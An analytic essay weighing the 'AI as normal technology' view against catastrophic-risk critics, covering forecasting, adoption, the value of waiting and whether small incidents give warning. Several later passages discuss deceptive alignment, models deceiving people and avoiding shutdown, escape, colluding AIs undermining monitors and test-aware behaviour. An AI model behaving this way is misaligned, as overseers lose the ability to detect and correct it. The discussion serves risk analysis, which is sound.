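In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won it before. This was a clear success for AI, but the prediction was mainly about trained teams, and luck can affect a single contest.

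Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a closer match to the prediction. A team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in the spring of 2026, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

The prediction has held so far, since the bots have only tied with people, but it may not hold for long. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the bots will now stall because much of the future is unpredictable for everyone. The AI Futures Project's researchers, who see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, would expect the bots to pull ahead. Two seasons of near-equal results are too few to tell which is happening.

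Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People taking an online quiz could earn money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a person with a financial incentive to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, whether steering people towards right or wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less.

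This counts against the prediction, but the people taking the quiz had little to lose, and the human persuaders were not trained teams. Believing a confident stranger about a quiz question is also very different from handing over a password or helping with a crime.

### Adoption outside the laboratories

Most of the economy has changed much less than AI research has. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter of the year, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had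 any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown.

The three surveys measure different things, so their figures can't meaningfully be added or subtracted. A business can count as a user when one department drafts advertisements with a chatbot, and an employee can count after asking one a few questions a year. The lower figures for daily use and for profit are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion. On the whole, these figures support their economic forecast that organizations will change slowly even when the technology is easy to obtain.

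Part of the reason may be that high test scores do not make a model a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### Fast laboratories in a slow economy

AI companies can adopt their own models much faster than hospitals can, and national averages don't show such differences. If all 5,000 employees of an AI company started using AI daily, Gallup's figure would rise by about 0.003 percentage points, since the United States has roughly 160 million workers. The same change might greatly speed up the development of the world's most capable models.

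Premise 3 is that an irrecoverable failure could come before smaller ones have taught people enough. Whether the speed of AI development or the speed of adoption matters more here depends on where the failure would begin. If it required millions of organizations to hand important decisions to AI, the adoption figures would be reassuring, because most have barely started. But an AI could also escape its developer's control, or a company could use one to seize power, while most businesses were still using AI for tasks like drafting advertisements. For those failures the speed of development matters more, and slow adoption elsewhere provides little protection.

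Faster development also reduces what people can learn as AI advances. If a government takes two years to put a working rule in place after an incident, and the pace of development has doubled, AI will have made four years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the rule takes effect. The rule would then apply to systems much less like the one that caused the incident. Slow adoption could make this worse, because fewer organizations would be using the newest systems in important jobs, where people might notice their faults.

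None of this establishes premise 3. A faster pace leaves less time, but nobody knows how much time there was at the start, because no score on a capabilities index marks the point at which a system could cause an irrecoverable failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power still applies, since a company can develop models twice as fast and still restrict what those models can access.

But restricting them may become harder as a company relies on them more. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude takes on more of its research, the company may lose track of some processes, which could become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. A laboratory in that position would be giving AI more responsibility without first confirming that the AI is reliable enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety depends on organizations checking this first.

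## Calling catastrophe speculative, and acting when mistakes are permanent

Another reply from Narayanan and Kapoor does not depend on how fast AI develops or spreads. It concerns catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user and causes a disaster. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call this a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. They want governments to pay for that research, but not to restrict people's freedom based on guesses about the answer.

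### The asteroid and the nuclear war

In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2 per cent reflected the limits of their measurements, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's estimate of a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war in the next decade. That estimate depends mostly on events that have not happened yet, so more observation would do little to settle it.

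They think catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid. The case for worrying about it assumes, for example, that organizations would give important powers to an AI that takes its instructions too literally. Research might show that such assumptions are false for the systems people build.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project reply that the difference is one of degree. Anyone estimating the chance of either disaster has to make a judgment with important facts missing, since someone who knew the future would put it at 0 or 100 per cent. Forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. The researchers add that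 Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

The AI Futures researchers are right about this. The asteroid YR4 is also a poor comparison because nothing people did while measuring it changed its path. The risk from AI depends on what companies build and how much power they give it, so studying today's systems can't fully settle the question.

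### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a model or personal judgment.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe current AI, and people are worried about future systems.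 The lack of a suitable reference class therefore undermines low estimates of the risk as well as high ones.

Models can estimate the risk from asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out roughly how often large ones occur. The nearest equivalents for AI, which estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, rely on much less certain assumptions and do not address loss of control.

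That leaves personal judgment as the basis for estimating the risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The experienced forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds.

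Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, defended the use of such forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), partly because tracking them shows who is usually right about AI progress. Tracking works well for common events but badly for very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than someone who didn't round up. A good record on elections therefore cannot show whether a forecaster's 1 per cent estimate of extinction risk should have been one in a million.

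They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field and take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom.

This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay, pointed out that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. They also concede in the essay's opening that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

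### The lesson from early Covid

The AI Futures researchers argue that waiting for better evidence has already gone badly once, with the coronavirus. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. "Growthers" saw cases multiplying in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" noted that most of the world usually does not change very quickly, and thought the worst scenarios unlikely even if they could not say exactly why. Cowen was unsure who was right but growing more worried.

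Some commentators at the time said there was no evidence that the virus would cause a pandemic, because the prediction relied on unproven assumptions, such as the assumption that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The AI Futures researchers think people should have acted on their best guess. They think Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect saying that when you are uncertain enough, "you should act as if you're certain that it's safe".

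That is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour many precautions that would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Covid also had a better reference class than AI takeover does, since there had been earlier pandemics, and doctors could already count Covid patients. The researchers admit that other alarms, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. One correct alarm cannot show how often alarms are correct, but Covid does show that a danger can be serious and growing before there is proof of it.

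### What waiting is worth

Waiting was dangerous in early 2020 because it delayed precautions while the virus spread. But waiting can also mean putting off an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by the economist Claude Henry that year showed that the second kind of waiting can have a value of its own.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owners could clear for farming. They know roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest's species might be worth. They can never get the original forest back once they clear it, but if they wait, they can find out more and still clear it later. A calculation that compares clearing the forest today with preserving it forever leaves out this possibility, so it makes clearing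 look better than it is. The quasi-option value is the extra expected benefit from keeping the choice open, and it exists only if people can learn something while they wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment speculative because research could reveal whether the risk is real. This creates a difficulty for them, because the chance to learn more can make it worth delaying an irreversible step. In their example of nuclear war, more observation would barely reduce the uncertainty, so waiting for information would achieve much less.

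An example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose an AI system would bring a company benefits worth 10 a year for fifty years. There is a 2 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, in which case using it would cause a permanent loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 2 per cent of 1,000, or 20, which equals only two years of benefits. If the company had to choose between starting now and never starting, it should therefore start now.

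But the company could also wait a year and lose 10 in benefits. If researchers learned the truth in that year, the company could start the system if it was safe and abandon it if it was dangerous, which would avoid the expected loss of 20. If they learned nothing, the company would start the system anyway and face the same risk as before. With a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth, waiting would reduce the expected loss by 10, the same amount as the lost benefits. Waiting is therefore better only if that chance is greater than one half.

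More generally, the chance of learning must exceed the yearly benefit divided by the expected loss. Changing the numbers changes the answer a great deal:

| Yearly benefit | Chance of danger | Permanent loss | Expected loss | When waiting a year pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Chance of learning above 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | Chance of learning above 10% |
| 10 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | Chance of learning above 5% |
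| 10 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Never |
| 30 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Never |

Slow research also weakens the case for waiting. In the original example, waiting five years for a study that was certain to find the answer would lose 50 in benefits and save only 20. If the permanent loss were 10,000, the same study would save 200 and be well worth the delay.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that researchers can learn whether a system is dangerous without using it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly assumes that society learns about risks as time passes, and finds that gradual adoption is best. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that regulators learn only from real use. Rapid adoption may then be best if they can withdraw the technology, even when they expect it to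 do more harm than good at first, because they will discover any harm sooner. If they cannot withdraw it, there is again a case for caution, although limited use may still be worthwhile for what they learn from it. Information about an irrecoverable failure would have to come from research or from weaker systems.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a technology can grow in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this policy gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately learns, and even if it cares too little about harm to others. But the regulator still has to start with some probability that the technology is bad, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a sound basis for one.

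Waiting could make AI safer as well as reveal how dangerous it is. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes an AI company that puts all its computing power into safety research before developing AI at the original pace. This cuts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 75 to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. These results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, and Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If safety research were much less productive than Gan assumes, the company could keep the risk low only by delaying long enough for a rival to overtake it. Gan also notes that a pause does not remove the danger from models already in use.

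Finally, waiting may lose much more than a year of ordinary profits. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work supplied the core of the objection, emphasizes this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. If a safe one raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching superintelligence immediately would give people alive today more expected years of life than never launching it, unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded about 97 per cent. When Bostrom allows for safety research, some delay is often best, usually less than ten years.

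Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out future generations. Counting them would make extinction a much greater loss, because they would never live. The calculation also relies on an enormous benefit that is no easier to estimate than the risk. Still, delay causes a permanent loss too, for anyone who dies before a cure arrives.

### Permanent harm from restrictions

Critics of the normal-technology view mainly emphasize the size and permanence of the loss. The AI Futures researchers want to prepare for a world with "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses models of growth and extinction to argue that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth paying for even if the risk is low. In the worked example, a tenfold larger loss affects the decision to wait as much as a tenfold higher probability.

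Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions can also do lasting harm. Limiting who may build powerful AI could concentrate power in a few companies and make everyone depend on the same flawed models. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that treating each new technology as an emergency could lead to a "permanent expansion of government powers". They note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance apparatus.

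The economics of irreversibility therefore applies to both choices. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where governments could commit money they cannot recover or allow warming they cannot reverse. A textbook, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), finds that delaying emissions cuts can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Early action is better when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. By the same reasoning, the recent acceleration in AI development makes postponing restrictions riskier, unless knowledge about the danger is growing just as fast.

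But people may be able to repeal a bad law, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the US government's controls on encryption software, which court rulings and executive action later rolled back. A restriction could still be an irrecoverable failure if it led to a permanent dictatorship.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state cannot legitimately limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an invented probability does not meet this standard. The AI Futures researchers ask whether government action against discrimination by AI, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns, would meet it either. The standard is a good reason to demand a public justification for restrictions, but it would be too strict if it required people to agree about the danger first, because they may still disagree when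 it is too late to act.

### Deciding without a probability

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. It can ask how likely the danger would have to be for a precaution to be worthwhile. In the worked example, with a 50 per cent chance of learning the truth, waiting a year is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2 per cent. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. The median estimates in the 2022 tournament were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Only the first is above 2 per cent, but both are above 0.2 per cent. Those estimates covered all AI development until 2100 instead of a single system, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it shows that people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of eight can sometimes agree on what to do.

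Narayanan and Kapoor object that if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability could justify almost anything. They compare this to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. This is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but it is weaker when the loss is finite. They accept that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy. Their case therefore depends on doubting that the risk is anywhere near 1 per cent, and their argument that the numbers are unreliable does not show that it is far lower.

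They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions prove wrong. Many of their proposals meet this test, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections. They also recommend cautiously promoting open models, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That policy fails their own test, because it would do harm if they were wrong about superintelligence. Supporting it means betting that the risk is small, even without estimating it.

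So refusing to assign probabilities does not answer the objection from irrecoverable failure. Premise 2 is only that such a failure could happen, and the lack of a reliable estimate does not refute it. The refusal is more effective against the demand for prevention at the source, particularly when prevention would mean giving up large benefits for a long time. In the worked example, never starting the system would mean giving up all fifty years of benefits, which would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above about one third. If the permanent loss were 10,000, the threshold would be about 5 per cent. Under either set of numbers, a risk as high as Krueger fears would justify a ban. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could reject the ban and still support a year's delay.

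## Why smaller incidents are expected to give warning

Letting AI development continue while researchers study the danger is safer if everyday failures also reveal that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect they will, because they think an AI system with a dangerous fault would make small, survivable mistakes long before anyone gave it the power to make a large one. If they are right, premise 3 is false, because people would learn enough from the smaller incidents to prevent an irrecoverable failure.

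### Failing the early tests

The argument is a response to a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because power would help it do so, the AI takes control of the world's resources, including those that people need to survive. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI this literal-minded would fail in less important jobs first, as in their example of a robot that steals paperclips. They consider this early testing a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology rather than a matter of luck.

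Game-playing programs offer some support for expecting smaller incidents to give warning. Developers trained one program to score points in a boat race, and it learned to keep circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing. Narayanan and Kapoor think that real-world agents trained in this way, to pursue a single goal over a long period, would be more useless than dangerous. The boat example fits their argument well, since the failure was obvious to anyone watching.

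The argument works when one fault causes both the small mistake and the large one. An assistant that wrongly deletes a few files could delete a hospital's records if it had access to them, so the first mistake is a useful warning about the second. But some faults might matter only once a system has great power, so small jobs would not expose them. Yudkowsky and Soares made this point with their comparison with a mock dictator.

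### What Narayanan assumes

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that Asterisk published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra pressed Narayanan on how much warning he expected. Narayanan thinks people should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety never depends on escape being difficult. If weak models spread first, society can develop an "immune system" that grows stronger as the models do. If strict controls contain every model until the controls fail, the first model to escape may be very strong, and nobody will have had any practice dealing with an escape.

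Cotra asked whether he was assuming there would be a clear warning sign before it was too late. He said he was, and that if no sign came, it would most likely be because people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

He gave three reasons for expecting gradual progress with plenty of warning. He thinks progress is gradual by default, and that people can make it more gradual by how they organize research. He also thinks that without this assumption, policymakers would face arguments like the one that governments should spend heavily now to prepare for aliens, who might land tomorrow without warning. The comparison with aliens is a fair complaint about untestable arguments, and it explains why policymakers would want warnings, but it isn't evidence that they will get them.

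Cotra worried mainly that companies would use AI almost entirely to develop better AI rather than other products, so the outside world would see few small failures before very capable systems arrived. She would prefer AI development to need billions of examples from real jobs, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first. Narayanan thought her scenario unlikely because he expects much of the learning to require real-world use. But he agreed that he would change his mind about a lot if records from inside AI companies showed systems rapidly taking over team leadership, purchasing and control of large sums of money. Both wanted companies to disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether this was happening.

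METR's findings about Anthropic have made heavy internal use look more realistic than it did in 2025. But Anthropic has kept releasing products, so outsiders still have many chances to see its models fail.

### Five conditions

For a smaller incident to prevent an irrecoverable failure, five things have to happen:

1. A precursor incident occurs.
2. People notice it.
3. They trace it to the right cause.
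4. They act on what they have learned.
5. Their action takes effect before the large failure.

An incident helps only if all five steps succeed. A company cannot investigate an incident it never notices, and even a perfect investigation is useless if nobody acts on it. The whole sequence can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent.

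Repeated incidents make a timely correction more likely. If five incidents each have an independent 33 per cent chance of leading to a timely correction, the chance that at least one does so is about 86 per cent. But the incidents may not be independent. If investigators misread the first because nobody understands how the model works, they will probably misread the next four for the same reason.

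### How often a small disaster would come first

In many kinds of disaster, small events are much more common than large ones. In a simple model, the frequency of events of at least size x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The exponent a measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

Events that kill at least 1,000 people happen 1,000 to the power a times as often as events that kill at least a million, because the second threshold is 1,000 times the first. That is 1,000 times as often if a is 1, and about 32 times as often if a is 0.5. Since every event that kills a million people also crosses the lower threshold, the chance that the first event to kill at least 1,000 people also kills at least a million is 1 in 1,000 if a is 1, and about 1 in 32 if a is 0.5.

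One incident may not be enough to teach people what they need to know. If they need ten, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the first ten kills a million:

| Exponent a | Events killing 1,000 or more, for each one killing a million or more | Chance that the first also kills a million | Chance that at least one of the first ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
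| 0.75 | 178 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3% | 27% |

These figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor if people learn quickly. Even with an exponent of 0.5, there is a 97 per cent chance that the first serious event will be one of the smaller ones. If people learn slowly, the exponent matters a great deal. Nobody knows the exponent for AI disasters, because there have been too few to measure it. It could also change as AI systems become more capable and each failure can do more damage.

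The calculation also assumes that small and large failures share a cause. Earthquakes of different sizes come from the same kind of movement in the Earth's crust, so scientists can learn about large ones from small ones. An AI takeover might have little in common with a software fault that crashes a train. Suppose takeovers have no smaller versions and are one fiftieth as frequent as ordinary AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people. The chance that a takeover comes before any such accident is then 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent, whatever the exponent for ordinary accidents. More importantly, people would learn nothing about takeovers from the accidents that came first.

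### From noticing to understanding

People learn about many AI incidents by chance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms, relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists do not find or do not consider newsworthy. Laws that require reporting help, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that gaps in the European rules could leave serious incidents unreported.

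Tests can give warning before harm occurs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe plans to turn their leaderboard of AI agents into an early warning system that would identify when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. Such a system could show that a danger has become possible, but not whether a given model would cause it.

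Tracing an incident to its cause is harder with AI than with most machines. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes tests in which models deceived people or took harmful actions to satisfy their goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only in scenarios built to provoke it, and researchers could not fully explain why it emerged.

An explanation of today's failures may also not apply to later ones. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to poor incentives in training, especially on tasks where good work is hard to check. The essay finds no sign of coherent hostile goals, but still argues that the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. If the essay is right about the cause, better grading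 might stop most of today's misbehaviour, but that would not show whether a later model had developed a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes.

*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI companies with OceanGate, which took customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible. OceanGate had fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors and cited them in response to people who feared it would fail. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

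The supplement argues that OceanGate had measurements but no theory of what a dangerous reading looked like, and that AI developers are in the same position. But OceanGate's director of marine operations warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it might fail within milliseconds, too quickly for monitoring to help, and the company fired him. Some experts therefore understood the danger well enough, and the larger failure was that nobody with the power to stop the dives listened. For AI, the theory may be missing as well, which would make the problem worse.

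### From understanding to action

Surviving small failures can make people less careful. They gradually come to accept departures from safe practice because nothing terrible has followed, a process called normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organizations behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Before Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had repeatedly found heat damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, although it was a sign of the fault that destroyed Challenger. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organization can complete all its safety procedures and still produce a catastrophe.

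The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that the response to a clear warning can still be too weak. When the first airliner crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, investigators quickly found signs that a faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the nose down. Boeing and American regulators issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second with the same basic cause killed another 157 people.

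Many AI researchers nonetheless expect governments to accept strict and costly measures only after harmful incidents or near misses, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). If they are right, an incident must both reveal a problem and persuade people to pay for fixing it. An incident small enough to survive easily might reveal the problem without persuading them.

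Competition could also weaken the response to a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts all competitors equally, whoever causes it. Each competitor decides whether to deploy early by comparing the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A warning may convince everyone that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but this lowers both payoffs by the same amount and leaves the comparison unchanged. A competitor that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's would speed up to stop the rival from deploying first.

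This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone suffers equally. That is reasonable for extinction, but after a smaller disaster the company responsible usually suffers most, as Cruise did when it lost its licence to run self-driving cars. In the model, a warning can also work if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make companies liable for the harm they cause. Institutions' responses to actual AI incidents are therefore important evidence of whether warnings work.

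### An AI that waits

The hardest case for this argument is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until misbehaving would succeed. If an early test sent such a system to get paperclips, it would pay for them and obey every traffic law, because it understood that failing the test would lead people to shut it down or retrain it.

A clean record can still be informative if tests would sometimes expose a deceptive AI. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is deceptive, and each test would have a 5 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive system. After 50 tests without a problem, their estimate should fall below 1 per cent. But if the tests would never expose a deceptive system, it would have the same clean record as an honest one, and the estimate should stay at 10 per cent however many tests it passed.

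Extending trust in stages keeps power away from dangerous systems that are literal-minded. But a system that hides its aims can obtain power by behaving well in small jobs, which is a serious problem for the idea.

Narayanan and Kapoor call deceptive alignment "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They note that developers already test powerful models for deception, and argue that progress in AI improves detection as well as deception. Defenders can also examine the system's internal workings, an advantage that investigators lack with human suspects. How much this helps depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it. If detection fails, defences outside the model might still limit the damage.

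There is evidence that deception by AI systems can give warning. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that fears of AI systems deceiving people and avoiding shutdown would matter only "in a fantasy world". Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes later research in which large models began to do both, although it remains unclear whether harm will follow. These models could not hide their behaviour from everyone. If models get better at deception gradually, developers should catch many that are bad at it before they have to deal with one that is good at it.

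Critics reply that this period may be short. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that current models sometimes mistake tests for reality, but that this is already starting to change. A model that recognizes a test might stop misbehaving in view of its overseers but keep the tendency to misbehave. If developers then saw fewer cases of deception each year, they would not know whether their models had become more honest or better at hiding it. The supplement adds that researchers cannot tell how much of today's bad behaviour is strategic and how much is a model acting out stories about AI, which makes each case easier to dismiss.

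Using AI to detect deception has a similar weakness. Cotra told Narayanan that misaligned systems might coordinate to undermine human control, in which case people could not rely on some of them to watch the others. Researchers at the AI Futures Project compare the problem to one the CIA faces, since it has strict computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are spies. They think monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they can give people time to develop better methods, but they expect these controls to fail against much more capable systems.

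Neither side has shown how quickly detection will improve compared with deception. But Narayanan and Kapoor made an important concession in the joint Asterisk essay, agreeing with their opponents that on the current path AI systems will remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They concluded that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. That advice is sensible, but it no longer relies on warning, because people would have to withhold that power even from systems that have never failed.

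### Misuse, accidents and takeover

Accidents should give the most warning, because nobody is trying to hide them and a faulty system will often fail in many places and to different degrees. The main exception is a fault that stays hidden until it affects every copy of a system at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and deletes data on a vast scale. Gradual release would help, because developers could fix a fault that appears in the first thousand devices before it reaches a billion more.

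Misuse should give a moderate amount of warning. Many people misuse technology, most of them are not very skilled, and they do not coordinate to delay their attacks until they can do the most damage. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Those attacks were disruptive but survivable, and defenders learned from them what to fix. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organizations that adopt AI slowly. An employer's early tests therefore do nothing to stop a criminal from using AI.

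The size of an attack also depends on the weapon. Unlike a hack of one company, a contagious pathogen may spread worldwide from a single release, so the first successful attack could be among the worst. Warning would then have to come from tests instead of incidents. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine an experiment in which AI talked randomly chosen high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, so that governments could respond in steps. If that result came without any earlier sign, he accepted that some kind of pause might be justified.

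Takeover would probably give the least warning, though the amount would depend on how it happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that people might lose control of an AI model gradually and then suddenly. During the gradual phase, people might see models exceed their permissions or catch failed attempts to escape oversight. An early, clumsy attempt would be a very valuable warning. But a patient system would avoid making one, and each step of a slow loss of control might look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

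Warning also requires people who can notice it. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for automated work, Narayanan argues that people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they oversee the overall process at enough points. He expects such points to remain in most jobs, because some of the work between tasks is hard to specify and hand over to AI. He thinks this could stop being true under full recursive self-improvement, and he considers regulating that closed loop better than limiting computing power. A precursor incident inside such a loop could go unnoticed because no one is there to see it.

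## How institutions have responded to warnings so far

Noticing an incident protects people only if they trace its cause and act before something worse happens. Institutions have sometimes done this well, including after disasters involving drugs and stock markets.

### Drugs and stock markets

In the autumn of 1937, an American company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without checking whether its solvent, diethylene glycol, was poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal law did not require safety tests, and a bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The following June, Congress passed a law that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it.

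That law helped the United States avoid most of the harm from a much larger disaster. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide there, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but there were only 17 known cases in the United States, where doctors had handed out samples.

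Not all other countries learned the same lesson. In 2022, the World Health Organization found diethylene glycol in cough syrups linked to the deaths of about 70 children in the Gambia. A country can protect its own people from bad medicines, but it could still be harmed by an irrecoverable AI failure that began in a country with weaker safeguards.

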